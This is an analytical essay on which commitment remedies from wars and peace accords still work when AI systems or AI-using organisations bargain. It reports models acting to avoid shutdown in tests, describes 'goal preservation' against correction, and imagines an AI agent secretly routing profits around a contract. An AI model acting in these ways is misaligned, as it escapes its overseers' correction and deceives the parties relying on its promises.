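# Which human commitment remedies survive when the parties are AI systems

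## Why agreements break down when power shifts, and how people have responded

A commitment problem arises when an agreement would benefit both sides, but both know that at least one will later have reason to break it. Governments and rebel armies face this problem at the end of civil wars, and so do rising and declining states in peacetime. Some researchers expect AI systems, and organisations that act through them, to face it too. The usual response is a remedy, an arrangement that makes a promise believable by changing what a party can do or what it gains by breaking its word. People have devised many remedies over the centuries, but it is less clear which would still work between parties that can copy themselves, rewrite themselves and change strength within months.

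### Why fighting is a puzzle

The standard analysis comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides fight when both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war eventually produces, saving the lives and money it destroys.

His model has two states, A and B, in dispute over something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and A wins with probability p. Fighting also makes A lose c_A and B lose c_B, measured in the same units as the prize. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers any share above p − c_A to war, and B prefers any division that gives A less than p + c_B, so both prefer any division between those two numbers. Such divisions always exist because both losses are above zero. The range has width c_A + c_B, so the more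 the two sides would lose by fighting, the more room they have to settle.

In an example from Fearon, two players can split $100 if they agree on a division. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

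The result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize. The third assumption looks the weakest because some prizes, such as a throne, seem indivisible. Fearon replies that states can usually link one issue to another, pay compensation, take turns or draw lots, and he notes that Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, since two rivals could toss a coin for the throne but nothing would make the loser honour the result.

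That leaves two explanations for war between rational parties. One is private information, where each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not and has reason to exaggerate or conceal them. If both players in the $100 game feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. They can't resolve this by sharing what they know, because neither has reason to be honest or to believe the other. Before their war of 1904, the Japanese knew their army was better than the Russians thought. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

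The other explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has any secrets.

### When a promise has nothing behind it

Suppose the $100 in the dollar example is a piece of land whose division either player can reopen next year, and one player's chance of winning a fight will rise by then from 50 to 90 percent. A fight is worth $30 to the other player today. Next year it will be worth less than nothing (a tenth of $100, less the $20 cost of fighting), so that player will have to accept almost any division. The rising player would gladly promise a fair share next year in return for peace now, but both can see that the rising player will then have no reason to keep that promise. So the declining player fights today, while the odds are even.

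A power shift is a change over time in how well each party would do if the agreement collapsed into conflict. In Fearon's full model, two states divide a prize anew in every period, and the rising state can offer the declining one the entire prize in the first. Even that offer can fail to prevent an attack, and Fearon derives the exact condition under which it fails. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. Neither side need misjudge the other's motives. The declining state can't rely on its rival's promise precisely because it understands those motives.

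The same problem arises in two related situations. The first is when striking first brings a large advantage. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealing does not help them, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly once may be killed. The second is when the thing being negotiated over is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns did not trust him to stop there, and a war followed that both sides had wished to avoid. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal models, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) use the term Ethelred's trap for cases where buying peace with resources makes the other side a bigger threat, after the English king who paid off Danish invaders. An agreement that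 gave a rival advanced chips or a trained AI model could have the same effect.

Fearon is cautious about how much real war his model explains. He thinks German fear of Russia's growing strength made Berlin more willing to run risks in July 1914, but that it would be hard to argue that this fear alone produced the war. A later article, *War Is in the Error Term*, objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a given crisis ends in fighting remains partly a matter of chance. The model is therefore much better at identifying which agreements are in danger than at predicting which of them will fail.

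### A rebel army that has to disarm first

El Salvador is an ordinary example of the problem. The government and the FMLN, a coalition of guerrilla groups, signed a peace accord on 16 January 1992 after about twelve years of civil war. Peace Accords Matrix's *Chapultepec Peace Agreement*, an entry in a University of Notre Dame database on how parties carry out peace accords, reports that a cease-fire began on 1 February and that a United Nations mission, ONUSAL, verified it. The guerrillas were to gather at agreed locations, demobilise a fifth of their forces at a time and carry on as a political party. The government's many commitments included abolishing two of its security forces, the Treasury Police and the National Guard.

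The guerrillas' weapons were the main thing deterring the government from breaking its promises. Once they had handed the weapons over, the government could keep its old police without facing an army. Its leaders may have been sincere in January, but they would have had less reason to keep their promises in December.

When the Treasury Police and National Guard did not leave their barracks by the deadline, the FMLN, which had been on schedule until then, refused to finish concentrating its forces (Peace Accords Matrix, *Demobilization*). The process stalled for several months. The grievances included the failure to abolish the two forces and the government's part in evicting peasants from disputed farms (Peace Accords Matrix, *Disarmament*). The UN Secretary-General's office had to persuade the parties to accept a new final date. By 17 December, 8,876 FMLN combatants had demobilised, according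 to the Peace Accords Matrix.

The guerrillas also held back, by keeping some of their weapons. ONUSAL had doubted their weapons reports from the start, and their failure to produce and destroy all their arms nearly wrecked the peace in May 1993, according to *Getting to Peace in El Salvador*. Searchers eventually found 114 arms caches inside and outside the country, and ONUSAL verified the destruction of the last of them in August 1993, according to the Peace Accords Matrix. One would expect a party that only half-believes a promise to hide weapons, but it is hard to tell how much of this was insurance and how much was bad faith.

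Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that this predicament is general and explains why civil wars so rarely end by negotiation. States that make peace keep their armies and borders, so if one cheats, the other is in roughly the same position as before. But the two sides of a civil war have to merge into one country with one army, so the settlement itself takes away each side's means of enforcing it. Disarming in steps only delays the danger, because at some point a group can no longer defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to cheat.

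El Salvador got past that point, and the peace held. But the accord used several remedies at once, so it is difficult to say which of them made the peace last.

### Five remedies

A party's temptation to break an agreement once it grows stronger can be reduced by limiting either what it will be able to do or what it will gain by doing it. Fearon points out that a rising state can have good reason to limit or give away the sources of its new strength, so that nobody attacks it before it becomes strong. European powers once had a similar practice called compensation, simpler than most remedies, in which a state that had gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

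An *outside guarantor* is a third party that protects the signatories, checks compliance or punishes breaches. According to Walter, the Anya Nya rebels in Sudan put off signing the 1972 Addis Ababa agreement until the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, personally guaranteed their safety while the parties carried out the agreement.

*Power-sharing* gives each side a fixed place in the institutions that could otherwise harm it. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, classify these arrangements as political, territorial, military or economic, though Bell (2018) warns that people use the term so broadly that it is hard to define coherently. The left-wing newspaper Green Left reported that the Salvadoran accords provided for a new police force that would include former guerrillas.

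*Staged disarmament* breaks one dangerous step into several smaller ones and makes each depend on the other side's progress. For example, the FMLN demobilised in fifths, so the guerrillas could stop when the government fell behind, but stopping delayed the process by months.

A *hostage* is something of value that a party puts at risk and loses if it breaks the agreement. In 1526 Francis I of France handed over two of his sons to the emperor Charles V to guarantee the Treaty of Madrid, which required him to give up Burgundy. Though Francis evidently valued his sons, he valued Burgundy more, and he repudiated the treaty within months. The boys stayed in captivity until 1530.

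Under *joint control*, nobody can use a system unless several parties consent. From the late 1950s until 1963, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles, and launching one required a key from a British officer and another from an American. A joint committee is a weaker arrangement. El Salvador's COPAZ included the government, the military, the FMLN and the political parties, but its job was to oversee the peace, according to Peace Magazine's *The March of Peace in El Salvador*.

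Nearly all of these remedies depend on verification, meaning any procedure that lets one party establish whether another is keeping an agreement. A guarantor cannot punish a breach that nobody has noticed, and the FMLN could halt its disarmament only because anyone could see that the barracks were still full.

### What changes when the parties are AI systems

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Goldstein, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems of broadly human ability. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies it to conflicts among powerful AI systems and among people who use them. Together they suggest five features of AI parties to test the remedies against.

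An army grows over years, through budgets and factories that rivals can watch, but AI capabilities may shift quickly. Goldstein expects them to grow with data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster still if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Even if he is wrong about the jumps, remedies that depend on inspection are unreliable whenever strength can change between inspections.

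Developers can change how a model behaves by retraining it, which alters its weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). A capable enough system might do this to itself, or hand its role to a successor it helped train. When a state's government changes, its treaties pass to the next government under settled rules, but no such rules exist for a model and its retrained version. Clifton lists self-modification among the things that could change bargaining most. It may help as well as hurt, because a party that can rewrite itself might be able to build in a promise.

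Anyone who has a model's weights can run as many copies as the hardware allows and store a spare almost anywhere. A full copy of a large model fits on a few disks, so it is much easier to hide than 114 caches of rifles. Copying also complicates the bargaining account, which treats each side as a single actor. Goldstein counts a swarm of identical agents working together as one possible party to a conflict, but that doesn't settle whether one copy's promise binds the others.

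Opacity makes both of Fearon's causes of war more likely. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret, so a rival can misjudge both what a system could do and what it intends to do. Clifton suggests, however, that machines may become able to verify parts of one another's internal workings, which people cannot do. Of the five features, opacity probably depends most on research that is still under way.

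Finally, there may be no stronger enforcer. According to Walter, a guarantor needs at least as much force as the party it restrains. Rebels and small governments can usually find such a power, but the strongest states have long had to manage without one. Courts, police and owners can restrain an AI system that is weaker than the institutions around it, so this condition applies only to AI parties that match or exceed the most powerful human actors, or to states of that rank that act through AI.

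### Who is bargaining with whom

Not every agreement that involves AI has all five features, and a remedy that fails in one setting can work in another, so three cases need separate treatment.

AI systems might bargain *with each other*, each on its own account. Both parties would then have every feature above, and much of Clifton's agenda concerns this case, including a danger that she or he calls

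 a commitment race, in which each system hurries to bind itself to a threat before its rival does. This case is largely hypothetical today. AI systems do negotiate, in experiments and on behalf of their owners, but nobody has shown one that holds resources of its own and faces another such system as a rival of similar strength. What evidence there is comes from theory, simulations and analogy.

*States or firms acting through AI systems* already exist. They are human organisations with budgets and addresses, are subject to laws, and can sign treaties and contracts in the ordinary way. AI changes how fast their relative strength shifts and how much of it outsiders can see. Clifton stresses that disastrous failures of cooperation could happen here too, among people with narrow but powerful AI tools. Human remedies carry over most directly to this case, because courts can still fine companies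 and inspectors can still visit buildings.

An AI system might also bargain with the people who run it. Few human relationships are as lopsided. The operators hold the weights and can retrain the system, copy it or switch it off, so for now the promises that can't be enforced are mostly theirs. If the system grew much stronger, the operators would instead have reason to doubt its earlier promises. Goldstein compares one version of this conflict to a civil war, with people and AI systems as two groups inside the same country. By Walter's reasoning, that would make it harder to settle than a war between countries, because neither group could withdraw behind a border.

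## Testing whether an agreement can hold: how fast power shifts

Countries often rise and decline without going to war, so a power shift alone isn't enough to break an agreement. The shift must be large and fast. Powell worked out how large and how fast, and his result can be used to test any agreement between AI parties before anyone chooses a remedy.

### The largest offer a rival will believe

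His model, like Fearon's, has two sides dividing a stream of benefits period by period. Either can use force to lock in an expected share of the whole stream, but force destroys part of it. Let B be what the whole stream is worth today, R what the rising side can expect from fighting now, S what the declining side can expect from fighting now, and R′ what the rising side could expect from fighting one period later. The discount factor D is what a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth today. Peaceful bargaining breaks down if

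D × R′ − R > B − (R + S)

An agreement fails when the amount the rising side can take by force grows, in a single period, by more than fighting now would waste. That waste is also the most the two sides can gain between them by keeping the peace.

The rising side can hand over all of this period's benefits and promise a share of later ones. But the declining side won't believe a promise that leaves the rising side with less than R′, because the rising side could fight for R′ instead. The largest believable offer is therefore worth B − D × R′, and the declining side fights if S is higher.

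Better information doesn't remove this problem. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it understood his aims, and so became more willing to fight. In the same way, an inspection regime that showed two AI developers exactly how strong each would be next year might lead the weaker one to act now.

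### A worked example

Suppose the two sides share benefits worth 1 a year and value next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, so D is 0.9 and the whole stream is worth 10. War destroys a fifth of the stream, leaving 8 for the winner, and each side has an even chance of winning today. Fighting is therefore worth 4 to each side, and the declining side will keep the peace only if it gets an offer worth at least 4.

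Next year the rising side's odds go up to a higher level, q, and stay there. If q is 0.9, fighting next year would bring it 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so it can credibly promise the other side at most 2.8 of the 10. That 2.8 is worth 2.52 today. Adding all of this year's benefits brings the offer to 3.52, which is less than the 4 the declining side expects from fighting now, so it fights. The offer is too small whenever q is above 0.83.

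This calculation assumes that from next year the declining side keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell gets this result because the declining side makes all the offers in his model. A stronger rival might well dictate terms instead, and leave the other side only what it could win in a war. If w is the share of benefits that war destroys and p is the rising side's odds today, the declining side then fights if

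(1 − w) × [(1 − p) − D × (1 − q)] > 1 − D

With the same numbers, that happens once q passes 0.58. So a rise of 8 percentage points is enough to cause a war in this harsh case, compared with 33 points in Powell's more generous one. Most real bargains probably lie in between. The table gives both cases for a few variations on the example.

| | Generous case: declining side keeps the savings from peace | Harsh case: rising side keeps them |
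|---|---|---|
| War follows if the rising side's odds next year pass | 83% | 58% |
| The same, with monthly bargaining and a steady rise | 83% | 58% |
| The same, with yearly bargaining and D at 0.99 | 76% | 51% |
| Extra payment now that keeps the peace if the odds go from 50% to 90% in a year | 0.48 | 2.28 |
| Time that rise must take for peace to hold without the payment | about 21 months | about 5 years |
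| Share that war must destroy for peace to survive any one-year rise from even odds | 29% | 80% |

Monthly talks make almost no difference (the harsh threshold moves from 58.3 to 57.9 percent). Power shifts only a little in a month, but the rising side can also hand over only a month's benefits in that time. Over the year, those benefits add up to the same total as before, and the rising side's odds at the end of the year are also the same.

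A large payment at the start helps. The rising side is already giving up all of this year's shared benefits, and it would have to add about half a year's benefits in the generous case, or more than two years' worth in the harsh case. Either payment is worth making, because the rising side would still end up with 6, compared with the 4 it could expect from war. But the extra payment has to come from somewhere other than this year's benefits, and it has to be something the rising side can't take back once it is stronger.

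A payment in chips or a trained model can both compensate the declining side and keep the odds closer to even. But it can also make the recipient the bigger threat, which is Ethelred's trap. Drawing on a later model of Fearon's, Powell finds that concessions of this kind can proceed peacefully if each one changes the odds smoothly. Between patient parties, a jump in the odds has to be at least w/(1 − w) to make war certain, where w is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of them, that is 25 points. He finds the same threshold for the advantage of striking first. Chips can be handed over one shipment at a time, but a model's weights are of little use until all of them arrive, so handing over a leading model looks more like a jump.

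Patience makes an agreement harder to sustain in this case, as the row for D at 0.99 shows. Patience usually helps cooperation, because people who expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by cheating. But the declining side is weighing one good year against a permanently worse position, and the more it cares about the future, the worse that trade looks. An AI system that valued the distant future almost as much as the present would therefore be harder to reassure than a politician with an election next year.

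A state can also be tempted to go to war when its odds of winning aren't falling. Powell describes how deterring a rival can cost so much every year that trying to eliminate the rival looks cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He seems to have thought that deterrence would work, but worried about the cost. Rivals that had to buy ever more computing power just to stay level could reason the same way.

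### How quickly AI could change the odds

Applying the test to AI requires knowing how fast AI can change a party's chances in a conflict. Nobody measures that directly. Researchers instead measure what AI systems can do on tests, and one popular measure is the length of the tasks a system can finish, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them.

Task length is a reasonable way to follow progress in software work but a poor measure of power. Each side's odds of winning depend on the gap between them, and may hardly move if both sides' systems improve at the same pace. Task length also does not show how many copies of a system each side can run, or whether it has the weapons, factories and network access those copies would need to do damage. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly argues that technical capability rarely translates cleanly into strategic advantage.

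The lag between a leader and a follower is more informative, but its meaning depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every six months, a follower six months behind has half the leader's capability. If it doubles every two months, the same follower has an eighth. So if progress speeds up, the gap in capability can grow even while the lag in months stays the same.

Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems through secret cyberattacks. The two sides might then bargain using different values of q.

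Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates of the date have quickly moved earlier since then. More than half of the participants also thought it at least as likely as not that, in the five years after AI surpassed people at most tasks, technology would advance more than ten times faster than before. This forecast is about technology in general, and Rendall and colleagues also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything.

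Military procurement is slow. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. If AI greatly sped up research, a rival might find ways to defeat such a system faster than its owner could modify it.

But slow procurement holds back the attacker too. A power shift that required new submarines, missiles or factories would probably take longer than the five years in the table, so even the harsh case would allow a peaceful settlement. A shift through software, such as a sudden ability to disable a rival's command networks, might take only months and fail the test in both cases. So the danger depends less on how fast AI improves overall than on how much damage a party could do with it before building anything.

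### Whether a lead could be decisive

The extreme case is a decisive advantage, a lead large enough that its holder could impose its will on the others without serious losses. In the example, the rising side would be sure to win next year and would lose nothing by fighting. R′ is then 10, the entire stream, so the rising side's largest believable offer is this year's benefits, worth 1. The generous and harsh cases give the same result because peace no longer saves the leader anything. The declining side does better by fighting now unless war would destroy more than 80 percent of everything.

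Some writers think AI could produce a lead like that. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that a lead of mere months could plausibly be decisive if AI progress accelerated sharply, and that the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, reports a related argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They suggest that the prospect of a rival's superintelligence could create windows of opportunity for a disarming preventive strike, an idea Lonergan treats as an example of the hype around military AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use much the same premises to argue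 against racing. They reason that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, a race to build it makes a great-power war more likely.

Much of this dispute is about nuclear weapons, because a state that can still retaliate after a surprise attack is very hard to dominate. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that technology has so far always moved slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability to strike back. It suggests that if the United States had had a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, both sides would have been strongly tempted to attack.

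Mobile missile launchers are hard to find once a state on alert has dispersed them, but Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, thinks that satellite networks and AI image analysis could still locate most of them. Defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but he worries that an attacker with better AI could counter each new defence before the defender could develop the next. He adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make an attack easier for leaders to consider.

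The doubters reply that an attacker needs to be almost certain of success. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani point out that nobody can test a first strike against the actual target. They see cyberattacks on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons as a more plausible threat than strikes on command bunkers, because some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where better targeting doesn't help. Even a 95 percent effective strike would be an enormous gamble. If that means destroying 95 percent of the warheads, 50 out of every 1,000 would survive.

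A summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* also says that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, partly because of ethical and political constraints. According to the summary, very fast AI progress could open dangerous windows of vulnerability, but armed forces are expected to take far longer to test and absorb a breakthrough than researchers take to make one. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, also a doubter, thinks countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile launchers even against superintelligence.

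*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models how a leading state might signal restraint. It also describes a forthcoming paper in which Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not give a decisive advantage, because of the technical conditions this would require. Estimates of the chance of preventive war vary widely. Among the writers they cite on preventive conflict, Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and colleagues, who wrote *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, at the low end.

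The doubters seem to have the stronger case that a lead would not be decisive, at least between large nuclear powers. For it to be decisive, a whole series of technical advances would have to work the first time, against an enemy trying to stop them. But preventive war depends on what the declining side believes, and the doubters' case is weaker on that point. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that preventive conflict over AI should be unlikely, but only to the extent that policymakers share its view that decisive victories will remain hard to achieve. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

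To get a rough threshold from the example, suppose the declining side thinks its rival might have a decisive advantage next year, and that otherwise the odds will stay even. It attacks once it puts the chance of that advantage above 44 percent in the generous case, or 17 percent in the harsh one. If war would destroy half of everything instead of a fifth, the thresholds rise to 78 and 33 percent. A state doesn't have to be convinced that its rival will become dominant before an attack starts to look sensible, but it does have to consider that a serious possibility.

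Patell and Guest find some comfort in this uncertainty. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is about to get one, or that the leader would use it to threaten the rival's survival, and each doubt reduces the reassurance the rival needs. The rival may also expect to catch up, in which case the leader's promise has to hold only until then. Some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived. But even a short lead is dangerous if it lasts long enough to win a war, because the winner keeps what it has taken after the lead is gone.

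All these figures are for an all-out war. A limited attack, such as sabotaging a data centre, destroys far less than a nuclear exchange, so a smaller power shift can make it worthwhile, although sabotage may only delay a rival's rise. States also have to consider whether sabotage would escalate. Two AI systems bargaining on their own behalf might be able to disable each other through software alone, and neither would have submarines to retaliate with.

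## Establishing who is bound: copies, edits and successors

Powell's test and the remedies both depend on each side being the same party next year as it is today. A guarantor must know whom to punish, a hostage must matter to whoever might cheat, and an inspector must know whose conduct to inspect. People meet this condition because each has one body, but AI systems may not.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a case in which it is hard to say even how many actors are involved. In 2030, a homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up the household's internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and launches a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and the logs show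 that approval came from a version of the assistant that nobody recognises.

If the assistant had promised to stay off other people's networks, there would be at least four candidates for who made that promise, and each would give a cheat a different way to evade it.

| Who the promise binds | How a cheat could get round it | What the other side has to check |
|---|---|---|
| One running instance | Start a fresh copy that never promised anything | Which instance is acting |
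| All copies of the weights | Edit the weights, or switch to a different model | That the weights in use are still the same |
| The organisation that runs them | Blame agents that acted on their own | Which organisation each agent works for |
| Whatever system comes next | Build the next system without the old one's help | How each new system was trained |

An agreement between serious rivals would probably have to name all four.

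### Copies that never signed

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and memory. Thousands of instances can run from the same weights, and a promise one makes in conversation does not affect the others unless somebody passes it on. An operator could therefore comply with the literal terms of an agreement while giving the forbidden job to a new instance. Every exact copy inherits dispositions trained into the weights, however, so copying mainly threatens promises that exist only in one instance's memory.

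Punishment is harder. Arbel and colleagues use the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is instead content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna might confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty all her property before a court could seize it. To deter the twins, a court has to treat them as two people and punish only the guilty one if they are indifferent to each other, but treat them as one person and punish both if they are devoted. In a real case, a Brazilian court made identical twins both pay child support after a DNA test failed to show which was the father and neither would admit it.

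If a thousand copies of an AI share a goal, shutting down the one that broke an agreement reduces the group's capacity by a thousandth, and only until someone starts a replacement. A single copy would be useless as a hostage for the same reason. If each copy cares only about its own task, a penalty on all thousand would fall almost entirely on copies that had nothing to do with the breach.

Nobody knows whether the goals of current systems belong to the model as a whole or to a single instance working on one user's request. Arbel and colleagues mention that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because some models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests. That should help if the goals belong to the model, but it does nothing for an instance with its own goals.

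An AI agent can continue after its weights are replaced. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describes OpenClaw bots, open-source agents that anyone can run on their own machine with any model. A "Soul" file of written instructions governs each bot. An owner could replace the model and keep the file, so a promise that covered only the weights would lapse when the model was replaced.

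Hardware that stops weights from leaving a particular machine could limit copying, and some forms of joint control depend on such hardware. But the owner could still change the remaining copy.

### A sincere promise and a later edit

The type shift problem, as Patell and Guest call it, is that a state's intentions can change. The usual models of how states signal their intentions give each state a "type", a set of characteristics that its rivals can't observe. The type that matters here is how much the state would want to use a decisive advantage against its rivals. The standard solutions assume that a state's type never changes, but officials leave, and those who stay may change their minds as domination comes within reach. Even a long record of moderation is weak evidence, because no official has ever held that much power.

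Suppose a state that is restrained today has a probability p of turning aggressive by the time it gains the advantage. Its rival would lose V by being dominated, and would lose c by starting a preventive war now. Waiting costs the rival p × V on average, so it holds back only if

p ≤ c / V

If domination would be five times as bad as war, the rival can tolerate a 20 percent chance of a change of heart.

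The threshold is easier to cross when the promise depends on an AI system, because developers replace and retrain models more often than countries change governments. Suppose each new version has an independent 5 percent chance of losing the commitment. The chance that it has been lost passes 20 percent with the fifth version, which would take ten months if the developer issued a new version every two months. At 1 percent per version, it would take 23 versions.

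This calculation assumes that only the state's character makes it keep the promise. In the model Patell and Guest use for penalties, restrained and aggressive states behave alike if the penalty is larger than anything an aggressive state could gain. A change of type then makes no difference, unless the new leaders want domination more than the penalty's designers allowed for. A penalty large enough to deter the worst plausible successor would be hard to find, but it would survive a type shift that would destroy a promise based on good character, provided it still reached whoever was in charge.

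Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can undo, at little cost, the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A rival that inspected a model in March would therefore need evidence in April that nobody had altered it since.

Patell and Guest's suggestions for the near term are mostly procedural. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer intends its models to behave. It could also require audits whenever somebody removed this guarantee, restrict access to models without it, and make changes to the specification through a public process. Patell and Guest expect that these measures would only slightly hinder a government that wanted to break its word. The public process may be more useful as a warning, because rivals would see any change made through it, but it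 would not help if a government trained an unrestricted model in secret.

A system that could modify itself might also resist such edits. Arbel and colleagues describe "goal preservation", a system's tendency to resist changes to its goals because they would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. If keeping an agreement were among those goals, this tendency would protect the agreement. But developers regard the tendency as a hazard, because they need to be able to correct systems that have learned the wrong goals.

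### Passing the commitment on

An AI system could keep every promise it made and still help to build a successor that had promised nothing. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. They consider a clause under which system n would refuse to help create system n+1 unless n+1 carried the same guarantee, including the same refusal to help create an unbound n+2.

The clause works like a proof by induction. If the first system has the property, and every system that has it passes it on, then all of them have it. But if one system fails to pass it on, the chain ends, and no later generation has any reason to repair it. Patell and Guest point out that developers cannot yet make even one system refuse reliably, and that making a refusal persist across many generations would presumably be harder.

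The clause also covers only what system n does. People could build n+1 themselves or with another company's model. Even without a successor, system n might help invent something that people could use for an attack, such as a new material or a general method of finding flaws in software. Patell and Guest conclude that a full guarantee might have to cover the technologies a system contributes to as well as its own conduct. Such a guarantee could rule out much useful research.

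The clause would do the most harm if it worked. It would preserve mistakes as faithfully as good principles by suppressing people's ability to change what AI systems aim at, which many safety researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. If the first system had learned a slightly wrong idea of what counts as an attack on a foreign country, each generation would refuse to help build a corrected version. Patell and Guest add that someone could deliberately use the same technique to make malicious principles permanent.

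Two changes would reduce the danger. The clause could expire after a few years, which might be enough for a rival that expects to catch up, though if it fell further behind it would face the original problem on the expiry date. Or the parties could allow amendments when both sides consent, so that they could fix mistakes together, but every system in the chain would need to recognise a valid amendment and reject a fake one.

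### Who may cancel an agent's promise

AI agents are not yet good at judging who may release them from a promise, even in simple cases. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested them in a simulated office chat. For instance, an assistant promises to book a room for Alice once a meeting's agenda is final. A later message cancels the booking. It may come from Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a software bot. In some episodes, Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all.

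In the study, only the person who received a promise can cancel it, unless that person or the operator's policy has authorised someone else to. Rank doesn't matter. The researchers wrote 1,440 episodes, used a quarter of them to tune the test, and ran the rest on six models.

When the assistant had no stated rule about cancellations, the models made two opposite errors. The smaller of two Qwen models booked the room in 69 percent of runs after Alice herself had cancelled, typically acknowledging her message and then losing track of it. The larger Qwen model never booked after Alice cancelled, but it dropped the promise in 89 percent of runs when an unauthorised colleague told it to. Another capable model, gpt-6.1-sol, did the same in 83 percent. When a colleague tried to revive a promise that Alice had cancelled, five of the six models obeyed in at least two-thirds of runs.

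A paragraph stating the rule mostly stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong people, but it did not stop the smaller ones from acting on cancelled promises. The researchers then gave five of the models a ledger, a written list of promises that the assistant updated itself and saw again after every message. With the ledger alone, the smaller Qwen model's rate of carrying out cancelled promises fell from 67 percent to 6 percent. But in 42 to 85 percent of the runs that contained an invalid cancellation, the models recorded it as valid, and they then acted on these false entries. The ledger and the rule worked best together. One model, gpt-6-luna, handled 83 percent of cases correctly with both, compared with 49 percent with the rule alone.

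The tests used scripted English conversations about small office tasks, mostly with one run per case and with the models' extended reasoning turned off. The scripted colleague gave up after one message. Someone trying to talk an agent out of an important commitment would be more persistent and inventive, so the error rates are weak evidence of how agents would cope with a determined rival.

The ledger result is still useful for agreements between AI parties. If a shared record lists a commitment, its current status and who last changed it, the commitment could in principle outlast any one instance, because each new instance could read the record. Wei and colleagues did not test this across instances. Their rule also explains why an edit that deletes a promise is wrong, since the party that made the promise is then releasing itself.

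### Organisations that cannot answer for their agents

One way to avoid these puzzles is to bind the organisation and let it manage its own copies, edits and successors. Treaties and contracts already work like this. They are effective because a state or company acts only through people, who can usually be made to obey the law.

Suppose two leading AI developers are negotiating an agreement to share their future profits so that neither has to cut corners on safety. One of them could instruct an AI agent to make its shareholders as rich as possible, and that agent could set up a second agent that earns money secretly and pays the shareholders directly. The money would never pass through the company's accounts, so the other developer could not claim a share. The other developer foresees this and refuses to sign. A state has the same problem with a treaty if its AI agents are free to ignore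 the law, because even sincere leaders cannot promise how those agents will behave.

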